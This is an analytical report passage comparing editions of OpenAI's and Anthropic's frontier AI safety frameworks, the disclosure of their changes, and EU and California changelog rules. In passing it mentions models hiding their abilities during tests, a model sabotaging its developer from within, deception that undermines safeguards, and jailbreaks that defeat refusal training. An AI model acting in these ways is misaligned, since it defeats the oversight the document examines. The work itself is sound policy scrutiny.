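| 1. Clarify how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate | One scale for risk before and after safeguards | None |
| 2. Define High and Critical, remove Low and Medium | Four levels | OpenAI had not used Low and Medium in practice |
| 3. Give criteria for what to track | "Tripwires" for any catastrophe OpenAI could reasonably foresee | None |
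| 4. Update the Tracked Categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Several, in a separate box |
| 5. Introduce Research Categories | No such group | Some risks need more research before OpenAI can measure them |
| 6. More detail on drawing out a model's abilities | Tests on base models and on fine-tuned versions | None |
| 7. Safeguard guidelines for each risk | A few general examples | Stronger models will need tailored safeguards |
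| 8. Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports | A scorecard | Better-informed decisions |
| 9. Clarify how to check that safeguards work | The same tests again, with safeguards on | The old method was flawed |
| 10. Deprioritize safety drills | Drills at least once a year | Constant red-teaming is more durable |
| 11. Clarify the focus on marginal risk | Nothing on rivals' releases | A rival's release could raise the danger whatever OpenAI does |
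| 12. Clarify the governance process | The same decision-makers, with monthly reports to the board | None |

OpenAI's announcement post covers similar ground under six headings and calls the changes "targeted improvements". It explains more clearly than Appendix A that Capabilities Reports are the old Preparedness Scorecard under a new name, but it leaves out the safety drills.

Item 3 is the best in the list. OpenAI now tracks a capability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, meaning that someone can trace how AI would cause it, and measurable with tests. It must be severe and "net new", meaning that attackers couldn't achieve it with the tools of 2021. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or nobody has a feasible way to stop it. OpenAI credits Meta's framework in a footnote as part of the inspiration.

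Because OpenAI published its criteria, outsiders can check its decisions against them, and the box on tracked categories gives enough information to do so for most categories. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the Research Categories because so much of the necessary knowledge is classified that it can't fully study the risk, a reason that fits the "measurable" criterion. It split the old autonomy category in three. AI self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, as a risk that could be hard to notice and impossible to undo. Self-replication and long-range autonomy became Research Categories because OpenAI thought its account of how they would cause harm wasn't mature enough.

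Within six months, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all stopped treating self-replication as a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards by itself, and all three disclosed the change somewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who analyses AI policy documents, objected to OpenAI's change in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed to a new benchmark which, in his reading, showed that models were already close to replicating by themselves.

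### Persuasion

The removal of persuasion got the most press. In the Beta, a model reached High if it could persuade people as well as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. OpenAI had written that a Critical model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The first of the Beta's two worked examples of how the framework would operate featured a model with a High persuasion score.

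OpenAI disclosed the removal of persuasion in Appendix A, in the box and in the post, but explained it poorly. Most of the paragraph in the box describes what OpenAI does about persuasion elsewhere, such as banning political manipulation with its products, investigating influence operations and supporting state laws on labelling AI content. Only the last sentence explains the decision, saying that the framework covers risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion fails, or why it no longer believed what it had written about nation-states.

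Mowshowitz concluded that persuasion must have failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. He thought this was a mistake, because people who have been talked into something may no longer want to undo it. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a weapons attack, so it made sense to deal with it through the terms of service. That would mean persuasion failed the "measurable" criterion instead. Both readings are reasonable, and OpenAI could have settled the matter by naming the criterion.

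Other experts in the same article were more critical. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk just as language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, said that persuasion could be existentially dangerous to children or to people living under authoritarian governments.

Besides political messaging, the old persuasion category included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up secrets or access). Version 2 puts deception in a Research Category on models that undermine their own safeguards, and social engineering in the one on long-range autonomy. These seem sensible places for them, but neither the box nor Appendix A mentions the move.

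### Low, Medium and the release rule

In item 2, OpenAI says it removed the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That reason is odd for Medium, which was the highest score the Beta allowed for a release. Removing Medium meant that OpenAI had to write a new rule for releases.

Version 2 changed OpenAI's release rule less than Goldman and Kahn suggested when they described a switch from refusing to release anything above "medium risk" to considering "high risk" models with safeguards. Under the Beta, OpenAI scored each model with and without its safeguards, and the score with safeguards decided whether it could release the model. OpenAI could therefore release a model with High abilities if safeguards brought its score down to Medium. Under version 2, it can release such a model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Mowshowitz called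 this a large retreat from the earlier commitments and then, a few lines later, "not a functional change", since the answer to a dangerous model had always been safeguards.

The bigger difference is in how OpenAI checks safeguards. It had planned to rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model, which item 9 calls a flawed approach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the website AI Lab Watch, explained that a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will refuse most of them in a test and get a reassuringly low score, but a determined user can get round the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat them. Staff now have to list the ways a harm could happen, choose safeguards against each and test every safeguard separately.

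The new method is better, but its standard is vaguer. As AI Lab Watch noted, the framework doesn't say how much assurance is enough, and "sufficiently minimize" would fit any level of danger. The old standard was bad, but it was a score that an outsider could have asked for.

Mowshowitz gave a fairer defence of item 2 than OpenAI did. He argued that every decent model was at least Medium by then and nobody objected to releasing Medium models, so the lower grades no longer affected any decision. He was still sorry to lose them, because four grades let him compare models and see how close each was getting to High.

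Appendix A lists the parts of this change in items 1, 2, 7 and 9 and gives a reason for most of them. No item records a change to the release rule itself or includes the old rule.

### The clause on rivals

Item 11 starts with the word "Clarify", as do three others, but it describes a new rule. OpenAI may now lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The Beta had no rule about other companies' releases. The new section on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists, sets the conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is.

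In the announcement post, OpenAI states much more plainly that it "may adjust our requirements" and gives most of the conditions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed.

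People who had read the clause closely were less critical of it. Mowshowitz liked that OpenAI would have to announce an adjustment, but wanted it to also name the rival and let a trusted third party judge whose safeguards were stronger. He worried that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse when the rival was well behind. AI Lab Watch called the section good but doubted that OpenAI would stay more protective. It thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit later that its safeguards weren't adequate.

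Another way around the conditions got less attention. In ordinary cases, the Safety Advisory Group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce anything at this step.

By April 2025, each of the three companies had written that its precautions might depend on what its competitors did. Anthropic had put this in a footnote but not in its changelog, and Google DeepMind had put it in the introduction to its framework but not in its post. OpenAI gave it a section, a changelog item and a paragraph in the announcement. Version notes ought to disclose such provisions as clearly as OpenAI's did, even though the verb in item 11 was wrong, but a company that looked at the headlines might well conclude that it is better to leave them out.

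### Changes missing from Appendix A

Mowshowitz warned his readers, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete." A comparison of the two editions confirms this. The last column of the table shows whether the new wording requires more or less of OpenAI.

| Subject | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of fine-tuned models | Versions tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning as an example, "if the weights will be released" | Looser |
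| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before a release that could plausibly reach a threshold; earlier if forecasts justify it | Looser |
| Outside audits | Independent third parties "will" audit test results and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI decides a release warrants it | Looser |
| "Unknown unknowns" | A continual search for risks nobody has identified | Periodic review of the categories | Looser |
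| Definition of catastrophe | Severe harm to "many individuals", or hundreds of billions of dollars | Death or grave injury of thousands, or the same sum | Looser |
| Experts making new biological threats | High for any new threat | Critical, and only for a highly dangerous one | Looser |
| Critical level for AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a way to double computing efficiency | A "superhuman" research agent, or a fivefold speed-up lasting several months | Looser |
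| Critical level for cyberattacks | Working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" | The same in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
| Misaligned models | One sentence, for models at Critical | Safeguards before wide internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity | Stricter |
| The board | Receives documents without asking; consulted on the Safety Advisory Group's members | A committee can request reports; no mention of consultation | Looser |
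| Changing the framework | A written case with evidence for and against | Review by the Safety Advisory Group | Looser |

OpenAI had promised only "key changes", but some of these, such as the audit promise, clearly qualify. AI Lab Watch considered the new version weaker but more honest, because it believed OpenAI had ignored the old one.

Not all of the omissions benefit OpenAI. The safeguards against misaligned models are probably the most important addition in version 2, and AI Lab Watch thought them much better than the one sentence in the Beta, though it was unhappy with several of the proposed methods. OpenAI left them out of both Appendix A and the post. This suggests that whoever wrote the list was summarising the new document rather than comparing it with the old one, though it's hard to be sure.

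Mowshowitz objected to the new AI research threshold because of a definition that the list leaves out. A model can reach Critical by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks), if that pace holds for several months. About three generations would pass before anyone could confirm this, and probably more, since each new model would speed up work on the next. OpenAI labels this a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent the leading one, so it is a backstop, but Mowshowitz thought it would come far too late to be useful.

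OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. That update was still in progress in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that a model might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's second edition dropped the compute interval for testing, as Google DeepMind's had ten weeks before. OpenAI had promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, the tightest interval of the three companies. The new rule depends on whether a model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold and on what counts as a "frontier model". Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same week as the new edition without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model.

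If staff followed the Beta's rule in the last row while preparing version 2, OpenAI's leadership has a document setting out the case against each of these changes. The public got Appendix A instead, and future editions no longer require such a document.

### Steven Adler and the fine-tuned tests

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, pointed to the change in the first row of the table. He wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Goldman and Kahn. He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that the update probably took a lot of work that nobody strictly required.

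The texts support him. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to run its tests on ordinary versions of a model and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". For biological weapons, that would mean training the model further in the relevant biology, as a capable attacker might, and then measuring how much help it gave. In version 2, testers should match their methods to the access that attackers will have, and fine-tuning is listed in brackets as a method for when OpenAI is going to release the weights. The relevant changelog entry is item 6, "Provide more detail on our capability elicitation approach". In it, OpenAI promises "a range of techniques", but neither the entry nor the post mentions that a required technique had become conditional.

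Adler's point needs some qualification. OpenAI still tests a version of each model that almost never refuses dangerous questions, so safety training doesn't hide what the model can do. It dropped the further step of making the model better at the dangerous task. It also treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a possible reason for a new assessment. OpenAI used the exception when it prepared gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. It fine-tuned the model to see whether an attacker could push it up to High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make in 14 business days.

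A decent argument for the narrower rule is that people who can only reach a model through OpenAI's own service can't retrain it however they like, so a test that assumes they can will overstate the danger. The argument against it is that a thief who has the weights can fine-tune the model as much as they want, and in the Beta, OpenAI used a model's score without safeguards to decide how well to protect it from theft. OpenAI made neither argument, since it didn't list the change.

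Goldman and Kahn's article includes no reply from OpenAI to the charge. "People can totally disagree about whether testing finetuned models is needed", Adler wrote in a statement quoted by CyberScoop. He thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it, but he mainly wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

AI Lab Watch went further and wrote that OpenAI had ignored its promise to test fine-tuned versions while the promise was in force. If that's right, OpenAI, like Anthropic the previous October, rewrote rules it had not fully kept. Anthropic had published a list of its four shortfalls. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the remark in item 2 that it hadn't been using two of its four risk levels.

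## March to May 2025: two short Anthropic updates and the dispute over their notes

Anthropic revised the RSP twice in the spring of 2025, with version 2.1 taking effect on 31 March and version 2.2 on 14 May. Each changelog entry is less than half a page long, and Anthropic wrote no announcement post for either version. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards. Within a day, critics accused the company of quietly weakening the policy in both updates.

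The notes for version 2.1 deserved some of that criticism. The notes for version 2.2 were among the clearest Anthropic had written, and the dispute over that version was about the change itself and its timing.

### A promise in three editions

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined only the levels it expected to need soon and promised to keep its definitions one level ahead of its models. Before first training an ASL-3 model, it would describe the abilities that make a model ASL-4 and write tests to give early warning of them. It would do the same for ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on. Anthropic called this an "iterative commitment" and stated it in four places in the document.

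The promise mattered because a training run can produce a more dangerous model than planned. A company that sets out to build an ASL-3 model can't tell whether this has happened if it has no tests for ASL-4. Anthropic also expected ASL-4 tests to be hard to write, since a misaligned model might be aware enough to hide its abilities during a test, so there was good reason to start on them early.

| Edition | What Anthropic promised to define | When |
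|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | ASL-4 abilities and warning tests, then the same for each later level | Before first training a model of the level below |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The thresholds that call for ASL-4 safeguards | No date, but in time to assess a model before deploying it past an ASL-3 threshold |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Any thresholds for which the new safeguards would be too weak | "In parallel with" upgrading the safeguards |

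Anthropic removed the original wording in version 2.0, in October 2024. The new version said that Anthropic was still working on the ASL-4 thresholds and that the eventual list might not cover every risk. It also moved the deadline from training to deployment, removed the tests from the promise, and dropped the levels after ASL-4. None of the eleven entries in its changelog mentions these changes, although Anthropic had just promised to record "any differences" between editions.

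In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote, "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations", where N is the level its models have reached. Someone who read only the changelogs would conclude that the commitment lasted until March 2025, but the policy had already gone five and a half months without it. The March entry is better understood as a late disclosure, which Anthropic could have left out because there was no longer any wording to delete.

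### Two records of version 2.1

Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped its old commitment in an entry headed "Iterative Commitment", the name of the old rule. The entry begins with the new rule, "a general commitment to reevaluate our Capability Thresholds" whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic reported the end of the old commitment in the second sentence and gave its reason in the rest of the entry.

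Anthropic's updates page repeated only the first of these sentences, almost word for word. It described version 2.1 as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds would call for more than ASL-3 protection. Someone reading that page would have learned that Anthropic had added a commitment, but not that it had dropped one.

According to the changelog, the old approach would add "unnecessary complexity" because thresholds don't naturally come in levels. This follows from the October rewrite, which gave each threshold its own required safeguards. One threshold might require stronger security and another stronger controls on use, so there is no longer a single set of ASL-4 tests to write in advance.

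That is a decent reason to reword the promise, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the deadline. It could have promised to settle the next set of thresholds before training any model that reached the current set, which would have fitted the new scheme just as well. Under version 2.1, Anthropic reviews the list while it upgrades its safeguards, and by then the model that required the upgrade may already exist.

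Anthropic also added a commitment to version 2.1 that partly makes up for this, but left it out of both records. For every threshold, it will describe the required safeguards "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold. Version 2.0 had no such general deadline. Anthropic had not yet worked out its ASL-4 safeguards in March 2025, so under this commitment it could not knowingly train a model that reached an ASL-4 threshold until it had done so.

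The changelog entry does well on the five questions. In it, Anthropic identifies the old rule, gives a reason and states plainly that it is dropping a commitment. The web note on the same change contains none of this. Anthropic does not explain in either record what prompted the update, which came less than two months before it released a model that it treated as ASL-3.

### The dispute over ASL-4

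The argument began on release day, when the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in his newsletter, Obsolete. Lovely cited the 2023 promise and wrote that Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

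Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wrote about the story in two forum posts the same day. He accused Anthropic of quietly abandoning the commitment, noted that the web page mentioned the new rule but not the loss of the old one, and told readers not to work on AI capabilities at Anthropic. He dated the change to less than two months earlier, as the changelog suggested.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who posts in a personal capacity, replied, "This is false." He wrote that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds, which he named as "CBRN-4" and "AI R&D-4". CBRN-4 covers models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and AI R&D-4 covers models that could replace a junior researcher at Anthropic. He said Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before release, found that it reached neither, and published the details in its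 system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Samin apologized and withdrew the accusation. He said he had glanced at the policy's table of contents, not seen ASL-4 there, and trusted Lovely's reporting.

Hubinger was right that Anthropic had defined new thresholds, but one of his labels was wrong. The policy requires ASL-3 security at AI R&D-4 and ASL-4 security at AI R&D-5, the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The number in a threshold's name does not always match the number of the safeguards it requires. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had also confused the two when he described the new AI research thresholds on X as "ASL-4/5" thresholds, although the policy does not mention ASL-5.

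Samin conceded more than he needed to. The 2023 promise covered tests as well as thresholds, and it was due before training. Lovely made this point in the discussion and added it to his article after Anthropic contacted him to say that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic had run the tests by the time of the release, but outsiders can't tell whether they existed before Opus 4's training passed the ASL-3 warning line, as version 1.0 would have required. By then, no rule required Anthropic to show this.

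Anthropic had probably done much of what it originally promised, but it had also removed the promise. Lovely said he had not meant to suggest that Anthropic had dropped ASL-4, only that its policy had changed since 2023. That claim was correct but narrower than his headline.

Whether Anthropic made the change "quietly" is harder to assess. It published no post about the change and left it off the web page, but stated it clearly in the document. Samin asked whether anyone outside the company had known. At least one forum user had. After the March update, that user compared the editions, quoted the whole changelog passage and described its last part as confusing.

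Obsolete later corrected the article on this point, but the correction was slightly wrong. The article now says that the version history page doesn't explicitly highlight the removal but links to a redline that discusses it. The redline Anthropic offered at the time compared version 2.2 with version 2.1, so it could not have marked the removal as a change, since the wording had already gone two editions earlier. The explanation was in the changelog at the back of the policy, as one of Lovely's readers pointed out in a comment asking for a clearer correction.

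The changelog was also hard to find. The contents page of version 2.0 listed it, but that of version 2.2, the current edition when the dispute broke out, did not, although the changelog was still there after the appendices. Anthropic put it back on the contents page in version 3.0. The omission looks like a formatting accident, but a journalist on a deadline and a critic who skimmed the contents page both missed the passage that answered their question.

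Lovely also asked what a commitment was worth if Anthropic could reverse it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that the company could change the policy at any time, said it was "rigorous in how we refine and update our commitments", and cited the rule that the board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely replied in the article that the Trust had fallen behind too. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors.

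The spokesperson explained who approves changes, which didn't address Lovely's main complaint about who hears of them. Even if a board scrutinizes a revision thoroughly, the public note can leave out half of it. Lovely proposed that Anthropic clearly flag any change important enough to need the Trust's approval. In practice this wouldn't separate important changes from trivial ones, because the Trust has no veto and Anthropic has to consult it about every change to the policy. Lovely also asked for a clear distinction between clarifying a detail and going back on a commitment, which is a better test.

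### The insider footnote

Version 2.2 changed one footnote in the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights from theft. The footnote specifies which Anthropic insiders the standard has to guard against.

| | Footnote in version 2.1 | Footnote in version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the controls must reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
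| Meaning of "basic" | Not used | An insider without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | An insider who has persistent access to those systems, or can request time-limited access |
| Later improvements | As part of preparing for ASL-4 | As part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

The old wording excluded insiders from the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state, while the new wording excludes those who meet either condition.

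The definitions matter more than the change from "and" to "or". Anthropic defines "sophisticated" and "basic" insiders entirely by access rather than skill, so even a careless engineer who can request an hour on the right system counts as sophisticated. The two definitions also overlap. Someone who could request access but hasn't yet fits both, although Anthropic presumably means to exclude that person.

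On the web page, Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It gave the new exclusion, quoted the old one and referred readers to the changelog. The changelog repeats both exclusions and adds a reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security.

In the changelog, Anthropic argues that the danger with weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considers this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. It also argues that the few employees who might be able to steal the model don't change the risk much. For AI research, it argues that the main danger is a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

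These are the best notes Anthropic had written for a single change. They give the old rule, the new rule and a reason, and Anthropic also published a redline. But neither note includes the definitions. A reader told only that the standard now excluded "sophisticated insiders" would probably think of spies, and would not guess that it also excluded any employee who could ask for access to the right systems.

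The notes also don't mention that ASL-3 was about to take effect. Eight days after the edition's effective date, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Anthropic might have had good reasons not to discuss a launch in advance, but it never added this context afterwards, and the updates page has no entry for the activation.

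### Greenblatt's objections

The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, wrote on X that he appreciated the protections, but that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet a requirement wasn't how safety policies were supposed to work.

He doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights or how many employees could get access to one. If such access included any work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, a large share of the technical staff might have it.

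Excluding those people could also weaken the standard against outsiders, whom it still covers. Criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Greenblatt therefore questioned whether Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organized cybercrime, as the standard requires, if it didn't have to stop a dishonest employee with the same access. He added that employees who think about security often ask themselves how easily they could steal the model. If the standard doesn't cover them, they have a harder time complaining that the company isn't meeting it.

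Greenblatt disagreed with both reasons in the changelog. He argued that groups that don't want weapons might still steal a model because it is valuable, and that it could then spread widely. He also argued that theft matters for AI research, because a thief could use a model that can do a junior researcher's job to speed up their own AI development.

The second reason also makes it unclear why Anthropic requires ASL-3 security at the AI R&D-4 threshold at all. It is the only ASL standard Anthropic requires there, and it mainly protects against theft, but Anthropic says in the changelog that the danger at that threshold generally doesn't depend on theft. If the standard is worth having, Anthropic needed a better argument for leaving out the people closest to the weights.

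His most serious concern was that Anthropic might have been in breach of its policy for some time before 14 May. The policy requires Anthropic to act as though a model has crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard when it found that it couldn't rule this out for Opus 4, it's hard to see why it needed to change the standard.

Greenblatt listed other explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. A late security review, which the policy didn't require, might have found a problem. Or Anthropic might have reached its decision about Opus 4 only after the policy changed, though this would mean deciding barely a week before release. He didn't claim to know which was true, and part of his complaint was that outsiders could rule out a breach only by trusting the company.

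Version 2.0 of the policy had introduced interim measures for cases where the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's own example is storing the weights on an isolated network. If Anthropic had been unable to stop insiders in time, it could have used these measures without changing the footnote. The board and the Trust would have seen the plan, but Anthropic would not have had to tell the public.

### The case for the change

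If Anthropic had limited time to prepare, it was reasonable to spend it on jailbreaks. Opus 4 raised concerns about weapons, specifically about help for novices. An employee who stole a copy and sold it to a criminal group would do something terrible but wouldn't give the model to thousands of novices, as a jailbreak posted online might. Greenblatt had some sympathy for the view that security isn't very important at the weapons threshold, but his objections were much stronger for AI research.

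The strictest measures against insiders would require a second person to inspect every command an employee runs on the weights, or cut the company's systems off from the internet. Either would slow research a great deal, and Greenblatt accepted that this was a real drawback.

The footnote sets out what Anthropic has to demonstrate, and Anthropic may do more. In its non-binding plans of October 2024, it intended to remove persistent high-privilege access to the weights. Staff would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a hardware device. Controls like these would hinder a dishonest engineer even though the standard no longer covers that threat. In the old footnote, Anthropic promised to reduce "most insider risk" without saying what that meant, so the promise would have been hard to check.

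The weak point in this argument is theft followed by publication. An insider who puts the weights online gives every novice a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic cannot take it back. The changelog concludes that the employees who might steal a model are too few to matter, but only one of them needs to publish it. Anthropic may think that this is too unlikely to design for. If so, it should have made that argument, since publication is the obvious objection to the one it gave.

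Greenblatt also gave Anthropic credit for keeping an updates page and explaining its changes. He thought that other companies' models were about as likely to have crossed the same threshold, with much weaker protections. He could criticize the footnote in such detail because Anthropic had published a redline, both versions of the text and its reason for the change. It is harder to examine companies that publish less in this way.

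### How outsiders find unlisted changes

To find silent changes, a reader downloads the old and new editions, converts both to plain text and runs a program that marks the differences. If the files are PDFs, a single added line can shift every page break and fill the comparison with false differences. After a full rewrite, it's quicker to go through the old edition by hand, pick out each sentence with "will", "commit" or "at minimum", and look for its equivalent in the new one. The reader then checks the real differences against the company's notes, and any that the notes don't mention are silent changes.

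Anthropic's site holds two different files of version 2.1 with the same effective date, so the version number does not identify a single text. In what appears to be the earlier file, the contents page lists the changelog but still has the page numbers from version 2.0, and the text contains a leftover Google Docs link. In the other, the page numbers have been corrected and the contents page no longer lists the changelog. These differences are harmless, but no note records them, and Anthropic could have replaced a more important passage in the same way.

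The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated snapshots of web pages, so a reader can see what a company's page or file contained on a given day. These snapshots matter most for web notes and announcement posts, which a company can rewrite without changing a version number.

Some outsiders also track changes to AI companies' safety policies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, maintains a tracker to catch unannounced edits. A tracker can show when a policy changed, but someone still has to read the text to judge whether the change matters, as the forum users who compared Anthropic's editions did.

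### One comparison in full

Version 2.1 is a good example because Anthropic links no redline for it. Version 2.0 has 23 footnotes and version 2.1 has 22. The missing one is the first, in which Anthropic had promised to specify "more precisely" its requirements for models that can do AI research once its models reached the checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks. That footnote belongs to a row in the table of thresholds, so a comparison of the two versions can start there.

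Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it had split this threshold in two and "provided additional detail on the corresponding Required Safeguards". Both statements are true, and the table shows the additional detail.

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for a model that can replace a junior researcher | At least ASL-3, with a higher standard expected | ASL-3 | Only as "additional detail" |
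| Security for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress | At least ASL-3, with a higher standard expected "especially" here | At least ASL-4, perhaps higher | Only as "additional detail" |
| Argument that the model's own goals are not a danger | Anthropic expects to require a "strong" one, with accountability for its reasoning and implementation | Anthropic will write one for the lower threshold, covering evidence on abilities, alignment and safeguards, and expects to for the higher | Only as "additional detail" |
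| How to judge whether a model can replace a junior researcher | Performance on representative tasks | No method given | No |
| Promise to specify the requirements later | Yes, at the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint | Removed | No |

The rules became stricter for a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress, with the minimum rising from ASL-3 to ASL-4. The security rule became looser for a model that can replace a junior researcher, because Anthropic no longer expects to need more than ASL-3. Anthropic turned its expectation of a safety argument into a commitment, but dropped the words "strong" and "accountability". The removed promise could count as a loosening or as fulfilled, since Anthropic had now specified the requirements in more detail than before. A forum user who compared the two rows at the time regretted the promise's removal.

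Removing the reference to representative tasks may turn out to be the most important change, because it leaves the policy without a method for deciding whether a model has reached the threshold.

In March, Anthropic settled on ASL-3 security for a model that could replace its junior researchers, though the policy had previously expected such a model to need protection against theft by states. Six weeks later, in May, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against employees with access to the weights. Each changelog entry is accurate about its own edition, but readers need both to see how far the requirement moved.

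Comparing editions has limits, because some of what decides a threshold isn't in the published text. In both spring editions, Anthropic says it is unsure how to set an exact line for weapons and that it keeps an updated list of specific abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It treats the list as sensitive and plans to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what it means, and Anthropic aims to clarify the wording in the next edition. Anthropic could therefore change the list, or its reading of a rule, without changing the published text.

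## July 2025 to January 2026: rules that require a record of changes

Until the summer of 2025, no law or regulator made a developer explain a change to its safety framework. Anthropic had promised to keep a changelog, OpenAI had published one without promising to, and Google DeepMind had no list of substantive changes. In the second half of that year, the European Union and California adopted rules on such changes, and New York later copied California's.

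The European rule is more exact than the state laws, but the changelog it requires goes to a regulator. The state laws require developers to tell the public, but only about "material" changes, and neither defines the word.

### The European changelog

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale, which the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet these duties. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, after nine months of drafting led by independent experts. A company can instead show that it complies by other means, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all signed the code.

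Each signatory to the safety and security chapter must have a framework that covers much the same topics as the voluntary ones. Under Measure 1.3, a company that updates its framework must include "a changelog, describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date.

The Code requires a company to record what changed and why for every update, so the company can't skip an entry by deciding that a change was too small. But the company doesn't have to include the old wording or say whether the rule became stricter. It also doesn't have to disclose what prompted the change, although a generous reading of "why" might include that.

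Measure 1.4 requires a company to give the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models, unredacted access to its framework, including the changelog, within five business days of confirming an update. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition by one of the drafters, reproduces the commitment on publication, which has companies publish summarised versions of their frameworks "as necessary". A company could therefore write a complete and candid changelog without making it public.

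The Code also requires companies to assess their own frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate or that they are failing to follow it. The assessment must record each time the company broke its own rules, and why. Anthropic voluntarily published a record of this kind in October 2024, listing four shortfalls. Measure 1.4 covers the framework and its updates but doesn't mention the assessment.

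Model Reports, in which a company tells the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, need a changelog too. Companies must usually send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. An official could compare the two records to see whether a company loosened a rule shortly before one of its models would have broken it. Outsiders have had to guess, as Ryan Greenblatt did about Anthropic's insider footnote in May 2025.

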